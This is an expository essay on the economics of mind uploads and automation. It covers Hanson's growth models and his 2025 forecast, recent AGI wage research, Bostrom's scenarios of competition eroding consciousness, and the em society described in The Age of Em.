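In this economy, population grows faster than output, so income per mind falls, as Malthus would have predicted. But the minds that multiply are machines, and humans can still become very rich. Human wages fall along with machine wages, possibly below what a human needs to survive, so the gains in the last column have to come from property, including machine workers or loans to them.

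After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan summed this up more simply in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon. Humans and robots would both earn subsistence wages, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. He added that if robots have no mental states, they no more consume their wages than his toaster eats bread, and the future looks extremely bright.

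The constant fraction is an assumption, and it applies to humans as a group. Someone who owns nothing has only a wage, which falls to a quarter of its starting level after four years (third row) and much lower after ten. Owners' share of the economy could also fall if they save less than others do. If their wealth grew by 35% a year while the economy grew by 45%, their share would shrink by almost two-thirds in ten years, though they would be about 33 times as rich as when they started.

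The falling wage need not make machine workers much poorer, because their main expense falls with it. An upload's subsistence wage is mainly the cost of its hardware, and the wage in the model, (I + c) × P, is exactly the rent on that hardware. Machine workers are therefore at subsistence as soon as investors begin to build them. When the wage later halves, so does the rent, so an upload can afford as much computing as before but less of anything that has not become cheaper, such as land. The model leaves out energy and other running costs, which might not fall as fast as hardware prices, so it may overstate how well off uploads would be.

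### Jobs that machines take late, or never

In the simplest version of the model, machines become able to do every human job at once. Automation is usually gradual, so Hanson also built a version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs on one side of a moving border and humans do the rest. Each job complements all the others, so when computers take over one job, the remaining human jobs become more valuable.

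The human wage in this version is proportional to output per person multiplied by the fraction of jobs that humans still do. If computers take over the first quarter of jobs, wages rise as long as output per person grows by more than a third. But if computers' share then rises from a quarter to three-quarters, the human share falls by two-thirds, and output per person would have to triple to keep wages level. In Hanson's example, humans' advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the job at the 25% mark. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers take four years to go from the first mark to the second. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but wages fall by about a quarter.

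The same machines can thus raise wages for generations and then lower them, which is how Hanson reconciled the historical record with his forecast. If there is a limit to how much better humans can be than computers at the hardest jobs, computers eventually become cheap enough to do every job, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the human advantage grows quickly enough without limit, wages can rise forever. An upload with a good enough body could do whatever the person it was copied from could do, so humans would keep an unlimited advantage only in jobs where customers insist on a human.

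Hanson suggested that some customers might value being served by a real human for the status it could carry. If people always spend enough on such services to keep labour's exponent at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages grow along with it. Workers would still lose at first, because at a given level of output, a drop in the exponent from 0.25 to 0.05 cuts the wage by 80%. Wages would take about five and a half years of the new growth to recover.

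Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience, so that producing more makes an economy better at producing. In this version, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. It is implausible that machines could destabilise an economy by taking over less than a twentieth of labour's role, so this result is more a reason to distrust the chosen numbers than a forecast. For his main estimates, Hanson assumed that technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. He found that treating software and human training as separate kinds of capital made little difference, but he did not consider new kinds of jobs.

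### The forecast for 2025

Hanson expected some readers to reject 45% growth out of hand, so he cited his own projection from historical trends. Its median forecast was that around 2025 the economy would begin doubling every one to two years, though he acknowledged that the uncertainty was large.

The date has passed. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026. At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years. Doubling in two years would take growth of 41% a year.

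*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) sets out the method behind the projection. Hanson took estimates of economic output going back two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, and described them as a series of periods of steady growth. Earlier researchers had fitted curves to population over such long periods, but Hanson was the first to use output, according to a later writer for Open Philanthropy. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Industry's doubling time in the model is 6.3 years, but actual output doubled only about every 15 years because the shift from farming was still under way. Growth in each period was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before, and another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks.

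Timing was the weakest part of the forecast. Hanson assumed that each period lasts until output has doubled about as many times as in some earlier period. The next jump was due in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, depending on the version and the earlier period he chose. He tested the method using only data up to 1900 and concluded that it predicted growth rates better than dates.

His estimates also varied widely. In June 1998, a message by Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, predicted that within about 50 years the doubling time would fall to between one month and four years. An article from the same month, Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used historical trends to put the change roughly a century and a half away. In that article, Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the change about quickly, because the technology would have to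 raise returns on investment worldwide. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, a message to the Extropians' list, asked how this caution fitted with the later forecasts. A possible answer from the growth model is that most inventions improve particular kinds of work, while machine workers would turn labour itself into something investors can buy.

The historical data have another weakness. De Long estimated most of the early output figures from population, assuming that consumption per head had long been roughly constant. Because this method presupposes Malthusian conditions, the figures cannot be used to confirm them. Two or three past jumps are also thin evidence for another. The failure of the 2025 forecast counts against this way of dating the next jump, but it doesn't test the growth model, which describes what would follow if machines could replace most workers and doesn't predict when they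 could.

### When full automation lowers wages

Economists have recently returned to Hanson's question and mostly ask it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do.

Much of the new work supports Hanson's view that automation raises wages as long as machines complement human labour. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, the labour share (the fraction of output that goes to workers) is higher than the level that would maximise wages. Further automation should therefore raise wages there. They attribute 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages in the main case, where it complements labour, but lowers them when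 it becomes a perfect substitute. Both results fit the early part of Hanson's story without ruling out the later part.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, come closest to Hanson's version with many jobs. They rank tasks by how much computing each requires, and assume that machines can do harder tasks over time. If human tasks have no maximum difficulty, and enough hard ones remain, wages may rise forever. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. In scenarios where this takes five or twenty years, output grows about ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual scenario, much as in his example. Wages can also collapse before automation is complete, and later recover if enough capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for humans.

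The economist Philip Trammell disputes the collapse. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower labour's share of it, and that theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. He objects that Korinek and Suh's low final wage depends on an arbitrary choice about how today's economy turns into a fully automated one. His own summary depends on how closely machines can replace people and on what happens when an economy doubles both its labour and its capital:

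| If labour and capital both double | Machines can replace people, but people still add something extra | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's simplest model belongs at the top right. He called its diminishing returns conservative, because they hold down growth and growth theory often assumes that output at least doubles. But they also make wages more likely to fall, so they are not conservative about wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 survey of the field, assumes that output doubles. Trammell thinks this is roughly right for today's economy, where natural resources account for only a small share of income.

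Even then, wages can fall if machine workers are cheap. Suppose output is the square root of the product of equipment and workers, so doubling both doubles output. Each human starts with 16 units of equipment and earns a wage of 2. Then engineers invent robots that can do everything a human does. Firms divide their capital between robots and equipment so that both earn the same return.

| Capital needed to build one robot | Equipment per worker | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Income of a human who owns 16 units |
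|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

If a robot takes 4 units of capital to build, firms shift capital from equipment into robots until each worker, human or robot, has only 4 units to work with. The wage falls to 1 and stays there however much capital the economy accumulates. If a robot takes 36 units, nobody builds one until equipment per worker has grown to 36. By then the wage has risen to 3, and it stays there. The wage therefore depends on the cost of a robot relative to the cost of the equipment it uses. Better equipment could still raise wages in either case, and Trammell shows that the outcome then depends on whether the technology that replaces labour improves faster than the technology that assists it. Hanson assumed that computers get cheaper much faster than anything else, so this effect also pushes wages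 down in his model.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about workers' total earnings. In his model, an hour of human work is eventually worth at most the computing power needed to replace it, and labour's share of output shrinks towards zero. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could raise total output by setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they used to. An efficient economy would already have made any such gain.

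The argument works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the robot example, workers who set up such a zone would also need equipment, whose owners can now earn more by building robots. Only workers who own their equipment could leave and still make 4 a year, which is why the last column never drops below 4. Restrepo recognises this exception for other scarce resources, but answers that total income from wages and those resources would still rise, and that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

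In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) focuses on land and energy. He argues that soon after AGI arrives, wages could fall if machine workers multiply faster than railways and factories, or rise if those workers speed up invention enough. But invention cannot continue at a steady rate forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, fixed resources become the limit, as farmland was before 1800. Computer hardware might then compete with crops for land, and humans might be unable to earn enough to buy food.

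Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't derive these figures from a model. A common objection is that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some work that they would give up less to do than machines would. Barnett answers that this guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but doesn't keep wages above any particular level. He also stresses that people could live well on dividends or welfare payments.

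Human wages therefore fall under full automation if machines replace people almost perfectly and either machine workers become very cheap compared with equipment or fixed resources run short faster than technology improves. Uploads would replace people more perfectly than most machines would, at least for desk work. How poor the uploads themselves would be depends instead on whether anyone is free to build more of them. In the economy where a robot takes 36 units of capital, the wage is 3, higher than before robots existed. The return on 36 units is also 3, so an upload that had borrowed the whole cost of its hardware would owe its entire wage to the lender.

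## 2001 to 2014: Bostrom's argument that the same competition could destroy what we value

Hanson predicted in 1994 that competition among uploads would eliminate frills, his word for spending that doesn't pay for itself. Much of what people value most could turn out to be a frill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that under such competition, intelligent life could keep becoming more complex and capable while losing everything that makes it worth having, perhaps even consciousness.

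Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001 and revised the text again after publication. He refers readers to Hanson's 1994 article for the economics of uploading and thanks Hanson for comments. Like Hanson, he expects free copying to push average income down towards subsistence, but he adds a much darker account of the minds that might do best under those conditions.

Bostrom was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. People who hold this view expect progress to continue because evolution has produced minds, language and reason, and recent centuries have brought longer lives and more knowledge. Bostrom answers that past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before producing anyone who could ask about their origins, everyone who asked would live on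 one of the remaining planets. They would all look back on a long run of success, so that run is poor evidence that success was likely. He adds that even if progress was bound to happen, the conditions behind it may not last.

### Uploads that hand over their thinking

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which Bostrom calls modules, such as those that do arithmetic or find words, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules may need training before they can work together, and one built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages everyone to standardise. Uploads then start to outsource, because renting a first-rate arithmetic module for an hour costs less than maintaining their own, and a hired language module can put their thoughts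 into words. Finally, a certified executive module scans an upload's goals and manages its life better than the upload could.

Some uploads might refuse to outsource their mental tasks to specialized modules, as some people still grow their own vegetables. They would get less done with the same resources and gradually lose out to the rest. Eventually, the economy could consist of modules trading with one another, with no conscious mind left for them to serve.

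Bostrom's scenario begins where Hanson's 1994 forecast stops, with minds that people can merge or split. Hanson thought it "particularly hard to project beyond this point". The difference matters because a faithful copy of a conscious brain should be conscious too, but that reasoning doesn't apply once someone takes the mind apart and recombines the pieces.

Minds may not divide so easily into separate modules. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists "an inability to become mindless outsourcers" among the things that could block the scenario. Bostrom considers the possibility that a mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it, and that both might need a matching executive module, so that the most efficient unit would be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect this. Human minds may be organised as they are because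 of the limits of neurons, which don't let us copy a piece of brain at will or send large amounts of data directly from one brain to another. Without those limits, the best designs could be larger, smaller or quite unlike a human mind.

Economists have long asked a similar question about companies, which buy some services but keep others in-house because finding suppliers and agreeing on contracts costs money. Bostrom mentions this work but doesn't apply it. It suggests that outsourcing could stop well short of the whole mind if dealing with outside modules costs more than it saves.

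An economy of modules could be far richer and cleverer than ours, but Bostrom would still call it valueless because nobody in it would be conscious, so nothing could go well or badly for anyone. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so the replacement of humans by machines is not his objection. Most people already think this way about complex things that have no feelings. They value companies and states only for what these do for people, and they don't think that a programmer wrongs a piece of code by erasing it, or that a surgeon harms anybody by removing the part of a brain that causes epilepsy. The total value of the lives in such a world would be zero, however large its economy grew. That is worse than a world of good lives but better than a world of misery.

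Bostrom asks readers to imagine this outcome and doesn't argue that outsourcing must lead to it. The modules would at first come from conscious minds, and nobody knows whether a language or executive module would feel anything on its own.

### Work and nothing else

In the other scenario, uploads stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom lists many things that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship, parenting and sport, and suggests that much of the meaning of human life depends on them. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the minds that multiply fastest may be those that do only intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, for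 conscious beings who still have interests such as humour and friendship.

Bostrom calls a world of unbroken drudgery "radically impoverished", a milder verdict than "valueless". Such a world would be better than one without consciousness if its workers found the drudgery mildly satisfying, but much worse if they found it miserable. The 2004 paper doesn't discuss how the work would feel.

### The argument behind both scenarios

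Both scenarios depend on the same reasoning:

1. Human traits are out of evolutionary equilibrium. They evolved under earlier conditions, and they don't lead people to have as many descendants as they could have today.
2. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection would soon catch up and favour whatever traits led to the most copies.
3. Nothing guarantees that consciousness, or a love of play or company, will be among those traits.
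4. So nobody can be confident that unchecked competition will preserve them.

People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough.

With uploads, the change would not take long, since he thinks their numbers could double in days or less. He adds that settling space could not keep up. Even if uploads spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow only as the cube of the time since they set out. Between the hundredth and the two hundredth year, it would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled just once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30. For the same reason, a government that promised every upload an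 income without limiting copying would quickly go bankrupt.

The step about consciousness and play is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows whether either would be useful to an upload. Bostrom says only that there is no strong reason to think they would be useless or to think otherwise, and he writes that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". This makes his conclusion easy to defend, since an optimist would have to show that the things people value will be useful enough to survive the competition. But his argument doesn't include a probability, and somebody who thinks consciousness is probably useful can accept every step and still expect things to go well. His practical conclusion is that if unchecked competition does lead to one of these worlds, only a single authority over the whole world, which he calls a singleton, could prevent it.

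### Whether display would keep music and humour alive

Humans also evolved under competition, yet they sing, joke and dance. Bostrom accepts that evolutionary disequilibrium can't explain this, because people in the Stone Age did the same. A common explanation is costly signalling. Only a fit peacock can survive with an enormous tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of fitness to peahens. Human displays may likewise advertise strength, wealth or good allies, which others cannot easily observe. If uploads also had to prove their qualities, music and humour might survive competition, and so might consciousness.

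Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve displays we value. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads may have less wasteful ways to prove what they are. Lenders already check a customer's bank statements rather than his Rolex, and future auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly. An audit would be as hard to fake as a peacock's tail, and would take far fewer resources for anyone with nothing to hide. Third, a display can use up resources without being worth anything in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth. Uploads' displays might be beautiful, like a nightingale's song, but they might also be as dull as a toad's croak.

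Uploads who need no mates would still have to win over employers, lenders and allies, so much depends on whether audits would work. Auditors would struggle to inspect a mind directly if nobody understood how it worked, as in Hanson's scenario. But they could repeatedly start an upload from the same saved state, tempt it in different ways and watch what it does, a method Bostrom later described.

The things people enjoy may have uses besides display. Young animals learn skills by playing, though Bostrom later pointed out that a copy of an adult already has an adult's skills and so has less need to play. Consciousness may be part of how a brain plans or learns from experience, in which case it could survive even if it had no use as display. Neither of Bostrom's works examines what consciousness does for the minds that have it.

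### When a smaller share is a loss

Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents might lose this competition and still survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling. He would count that as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Suppose a million equally useful asteroids have no owner. A eudaemonic clan and a joyless clan start with one asteroid each and respect each other's property. The joyless clan doubles its holdings every 10 years. The eudaemonic clan spends a little on pleasure, so it takes 11 years to double. After about 196 years, all the asteroids have been claimed, and the eudaemonic clan owns about 226,000 of them, having never lost any. If it had been alone, it would have owned all one million only about 24 years later.

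Bostrom recognises that a fall in eudaemonic agents' share is not always bad. Robots without feelings could own property and still leave them better off, if the robots added enough to the total. A smaller share is a loss when eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had more, as with the asteroids.

Bostrom draws on an earlier model of what might happen in unclaimed space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined colonists who send "seeds" to other stars, where each surviving seed grows into a colony and launches its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached, so each star belongs to whoever gets there first. After enough generations, only colonists who advance at the highest sustainable average speed remain at the frontier. Their colonies barely replace themselves, since on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another. Hanson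 compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and the rapid colonization he described would leave many resources unused. Colonists in such a hurry would ignore anything that takes a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's light. Slower colonists could follow and use what was left. Eudaemonic settlers might therefore get more than Bostrom's account suggests, though only from resources their competitors had passed over.

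It is also uncertain how widely the pressure for speed would apply. Wei Dai, whom both authors thank for comments, suggested on the Extropians' list that it might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last very long, but said somebody would have to work out a model. *Space races* notes that Hanson assumes short hops and therefore many generations. Colonists who cross enormous distances in one journey go through few generations, so selection has less opportunity to act. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

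Bostrom doubts that ordinary property rights would protect eudaemonic agents, even in settled territory. More productive competitors might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents, or their copies, might lose interest in play and company over time, with no guarantee that equally many would change in the other direction. Bostrom also sees a free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic lives to exist in the distant future, but each can do little alone, so each spends their money on something else.

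He also describes how eudaemonic agents could survive an outright war. The two kinds of agent would probably not fight as opposing camps, since each alliance might contain both. Advanced minds might also be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had. Eudaemonic agents on the winning side would then be permanently safe.

### Whether the work would be enjoyable

Ten years later, *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014) asked how an upload's work would feel. It is a section of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is mainly about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. The chapter considers a world of many competing minds and starts from an economy like Hanson's, with little regulation and secure property. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose this case because standard economics can analyse it most easily, not because he thinks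 it the most likely.

In the chapter, Bostrom gives private property more credit than he did in the 2004 paper. A clan whose numbers grew more slowly than its capital could become richer per head, while clans that copied themselves without limit stayed poor. If governments took from the careful clans to support each new copy, poverty would spread to everyone. Ordinary humans might also live on their savings. But Bostrom imagines that if their numbers kept growing, they might take drugs to slow their metabolism, and perhaps end up as barely conscious brains in vats that still qualify for a pension. *Superintelligence 18*, written for an online reading group, doesn't consider this especially likely, and says humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and didn't multiply too much.

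Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether uploads would be slaves or paid workers. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on upkeep, which an owner would have to pay for a slave anyway. If the law made employers pay more, investors could copy workers who would willingly give the extra money back. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson, who later defended such lives at length, objected that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave". Bostrom's comparison covers only income, and a free worker can also leave a cruel employer or refuse to let anyone make more copies.

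Many of these workers might live for only one day. An upload that needs sleep produces nothing while it rests, so an employer could erase each tired copy in the evening and start a new one from a rested state saved earlier. The new copy would remember nothing of the previous day, so it couldn't write a book, but a trained shop assistant may only need to remember the last twenty minutes. Other copies would run for years so that they could learn, and employers would use the best of them as templates for millions of new workers a day. Bostrom's typical worker remembers coming top of the class after years of training, then taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech, and it is impatient to start. It doesn't worry much about dying at the end of the day, because employers would have selected a template without that worry.

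Bostrom warns against judging this life by asking how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones again. He finds surveys of people today moderately more relevant. People worldwide rate their happiness at about 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings, the balance comes to about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are somewhat happier. Bostrom introduces these figures as evidence about working hours, but the questions cover life in general, including evenings, holidays and time with friends. The answers suggest that people can be fairly happy in lives that contain a lot of work, but not that they enjoy the work itself.

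For Bostrom, the main difficulty is that owners could adjust an upload's feelings directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. We could then infer little about how it felt from its circumstances. In a lightly regulated economy, owners would choose whatever feelings gave them the best return, so he reduces the question to which feelings make a worker most productive.

The surveys might still be of some help, because if people are moderately happy in almost every time, place and occupation, then moderate happiness has presumably been useful and might be useful to uploads too. But what was useful to hunter-gatherers may be useless to modified uploads. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have helped people by impressing others, who took it as a sign of good health, standing and prospects. An upload that employers can audit may have no need to impress anyone. Happy workers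 might also use more energy, or indulge in flights of fancy that most employers don't want. The most productive state in most jobs could be a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom compares the worst case to running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles for another 49 years, with no break until death.

Bostrom also makes the opposite case, that uploads could live well. They need never be ill or injured, and they could work in virtual mountaintop palaces or beside a blue lagoon, well fed, comfortably dressed and free from noise and insects. He thinks it perfectly possible that people work best in a state of joyful eagerness, and if they do, the upload economy could be "quite paradisiacal".

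An employer who copies one template millions of times has good reason to care about small gains, so competition could magnify even a slight difference in productivity between moods. If either anxious or cheerful workers produced just 1% more than the other group, almost everybody in the trade might have the more productive mood. Experiments on how mood affects people's work would therefore be better evidence of how uploads would feel than surveys of happiness, at least for uploads that still closely resemble humans, but Bostrom cites no such experiments. He concludes that nobody knows how the work would feel. He recommends making sure that somebody could intervene if things went badly, and that uploads could choose death if their lives became worse than not existing.

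### A world with no one to benefit

Bostrom expected the age of uploads to be very short. Millions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers could work on AI around the clock, some thinking far faster than people do, and would soon design minds superior to their own. How uploads felt about their work would then matter only briefly, and the minds that replaced them might feel neither pleasure nor pain. Bostrom suggested that feelings may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial mind. Such a mind might instead use a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible outcome.

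Bostrom then retells the story of the outsourcers in the chapter, with an added condition. In 2004, he wrote that the hobbyists who kept their own faculties would lose out because they were less efficient. Ten years later, he wrote that they would lose out if resources flowed, on balance, from less efficient to more efficient participants. Secure property might prevent that flow, but it would not stop the hobbyists' competitors from claiming most of whatever had no owner, as the joyless clan did with the asteroids.

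Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a "Disneyland without children", a society full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. In a note, he acknowledges that it is hard to say whether the systems in such a society would be conscious, because nobody knows which systems would arise or which kinds of structure have consciousness. Competition could therefore remove consciousness without anyone noticing, since the remaining systems might behave just as intelligently.

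The blogger Scott Alexander drew a firmer conclusion from the book. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he was "pretty sure" that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another must eliminate everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Bostrom's argument does not support a conclusion this strong, which follows only if none of these things ever adds as much to productivity as it takes away. In a part of the essay he called "total crackpottery", Alexander also saw a faint hope that patterns in the activity of such an economy might begin to reproduce and evolve, as living things once arose from chemistry, until conscious beings appeared again on a larger scale.

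## 2016: how the society described in The Age of Em works

Bostrom's outsourcers could exist only after somebody had learned to take minds apart. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an earlier period, when people can copy emulated brains, which Hanson calls ems, but can barely alter them. The book develops the scenario from his 1994 article, which he had mostly set aside for twenty years, in almost 400 pages on subjects ranging from cooling pipes to swearing.

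Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. His economic analysis uses supply and demand, with many competitors and little regulation. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. If the analysis were useless whenever those assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

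### A thousand originals

An employer who can copy the best worker has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 copy clans, though in a later interview on The Jim Rutt Show he spoke of a few hundred originals. A thousand people out of ten billion is one in ten million, and Hanson compares the typical em with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

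He guesses what such ems would be like by looking at how very productive people differ from others today. They tend to be smarter and more conscientious, and are more often married, religious and awake early in the morning. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he calls predictions of this kind weak. That seems right, since a pattern among ordinary workers may not hold for one person in ten million, and success may lead to marriage rather than result from it. The prediction that ems would be workaholics is better supported, because employers would select for it directly.

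The first scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson expects volunteers, mostly people at the peak of their careers. Employers would soon prefer young people who could learn em jobs from the start. In the Future Thinkers interview *FTP030*, he imagines firms asking parents for permission to scan a promising child. Most working ems would still have lived 50 or more subjective years, because employers would make most copies of workers at their most productive age.

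Clans could give their workers superb training because they could copy a trained worker many times. If a clan trained 100 copies for ten years each and then made a million copies of the best one, the training would come to less than nine hours per worker. The clan would want the trainees to turn out as differently as possible, since it would copy only the best one, but it would want the million workers to be reliably alike.

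### Pay, hours and comfort

Hanson expects that once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware rental and utilities. Four times subsistence would be a comfortable income, so how well most ems live depends largely on where their wages fall in this range. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* asked whether typical pay would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. A commenter on the review, evidently Hanson, guessed 10%.

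Talent would hardly raise anyone's pay. A firm could copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as a janitor, so both would earn about the same, apart from the cost of training. In a passage that Caplan quoted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do now, because lawyers would no longer be so much more expensive.

Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out to Caplan that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or roughly six 12-hour days. Human minds can evidently keep up such hours, though this doesn't show that they do their best work that way.

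Most of an em's income goes on running its own mind, with about as much spent on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware. Its surroundings cost very little. Most ems would work at virtual desks, and a beautiful office takes no more computing than a grimy one, although employers would avoid views that distracted their staff. Intelligent companions are more expensive, because each needs a mind that costs as much to run as any other worker's. Bayesian Investor suggests that one could equally well describe ems as rich people with very high living expenses. Hanson discusses near the end of the book whether comfortable surroundings and long hours add up to a good life.

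### Rested copies and short-lived copies

Bostrom's method of starting each shift with a rested copy and erasing it when it tires would work for ems too. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose operations are unrelated, so a fresh copy can take over between any two of them. The hospital would have to provide only one holiday, since it could make every later copy from the surgeon as they were just after it.

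Hanson's version is the "spur", a copy that an em splits off for one task and that ends or retires when the task is done. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, often in about an hour. He bases the hour on fatigue research, which found that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance for each minute they work and regain about 1% for each minute they rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes a six-minute break to restore. A spur could stop instead of taking the break.

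Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a task to a half or a third. An em who works 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, while a spur works for almost its whole existence. Jobs that depend on getting to know customers or tools would still need an em who carries on from one day to the next.

As in 1994, Hanson expects selection to favour minds that regard the end of a copy as forgetting rather than death, though he says this doesn't make them philosophically correct. But forgetting would annoy colleagues, who would have to repeat whatever they had told the copy. His solution is for employers to copy whole teams, which then work together and end or retire together, so no member remembers what the others have forgotten.

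### The plumber who remembers a life of leisure

Hanson's best example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day, when the plumber is ready for work, the employer makes enough copies for 1,000 plumbers to each do a two-hour job. When they finish, all but one end. The remaining plumber has the rest of the day off and sleeps, and the employer copies that plumber the next day.

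The table compares one day in this arrangement with one day for an em who works 12 hours and makes no copies, assuming that all the ems run at the same speed.

| | One em working 12 hours | 1,000 plumbers working two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work done | 12 | 2,000 |
| Hours of leisure and sleep | 12 | 22 |
| Hours of hardware used | 24 | 2,022 |
| Hardware hours per hour of work | 2.00 | 1.01 |
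| Share of all hours spent working | 50% | 98.9% |
| Work the em remembers the next day | 12 hours | 2 hours |

The employer thus gets an hour of work for about half as much hardware, even though the plumber who carries on has 22 hours off every day. Hanson says the plumber works over 99% of the time, which is correct if you exclude eight hours of sleep. After 20 years, the plumbers have worked a total of 14.6 million hours, and the one who is left remembers 14,600 of them.

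Nobody has to deceive the plumbers. Hanson says they would know the facts if asked, and compares them to people today who talk themselves into being content with going to work every morning. But their memories are very unrepresentative of plumbers' lives. Each of the thousand feels like somebody with an easy life who happens to be at work just now. If a researcher asked how they usually spend their time, they would all describe the life of the one who carries on, though almost none of the hours plumbers live through are like that.

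### Speed and slow retirement

Employers could also run ems at speeds from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Managers would tend to run fast. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gave the example of replacing a firm's top 21 bosses with one who ran 21 times as fast and no longer had to hold meetings with the other 20. Ems could also run fast during leisure, so that one could have a whole day off and return to work two minutes later.

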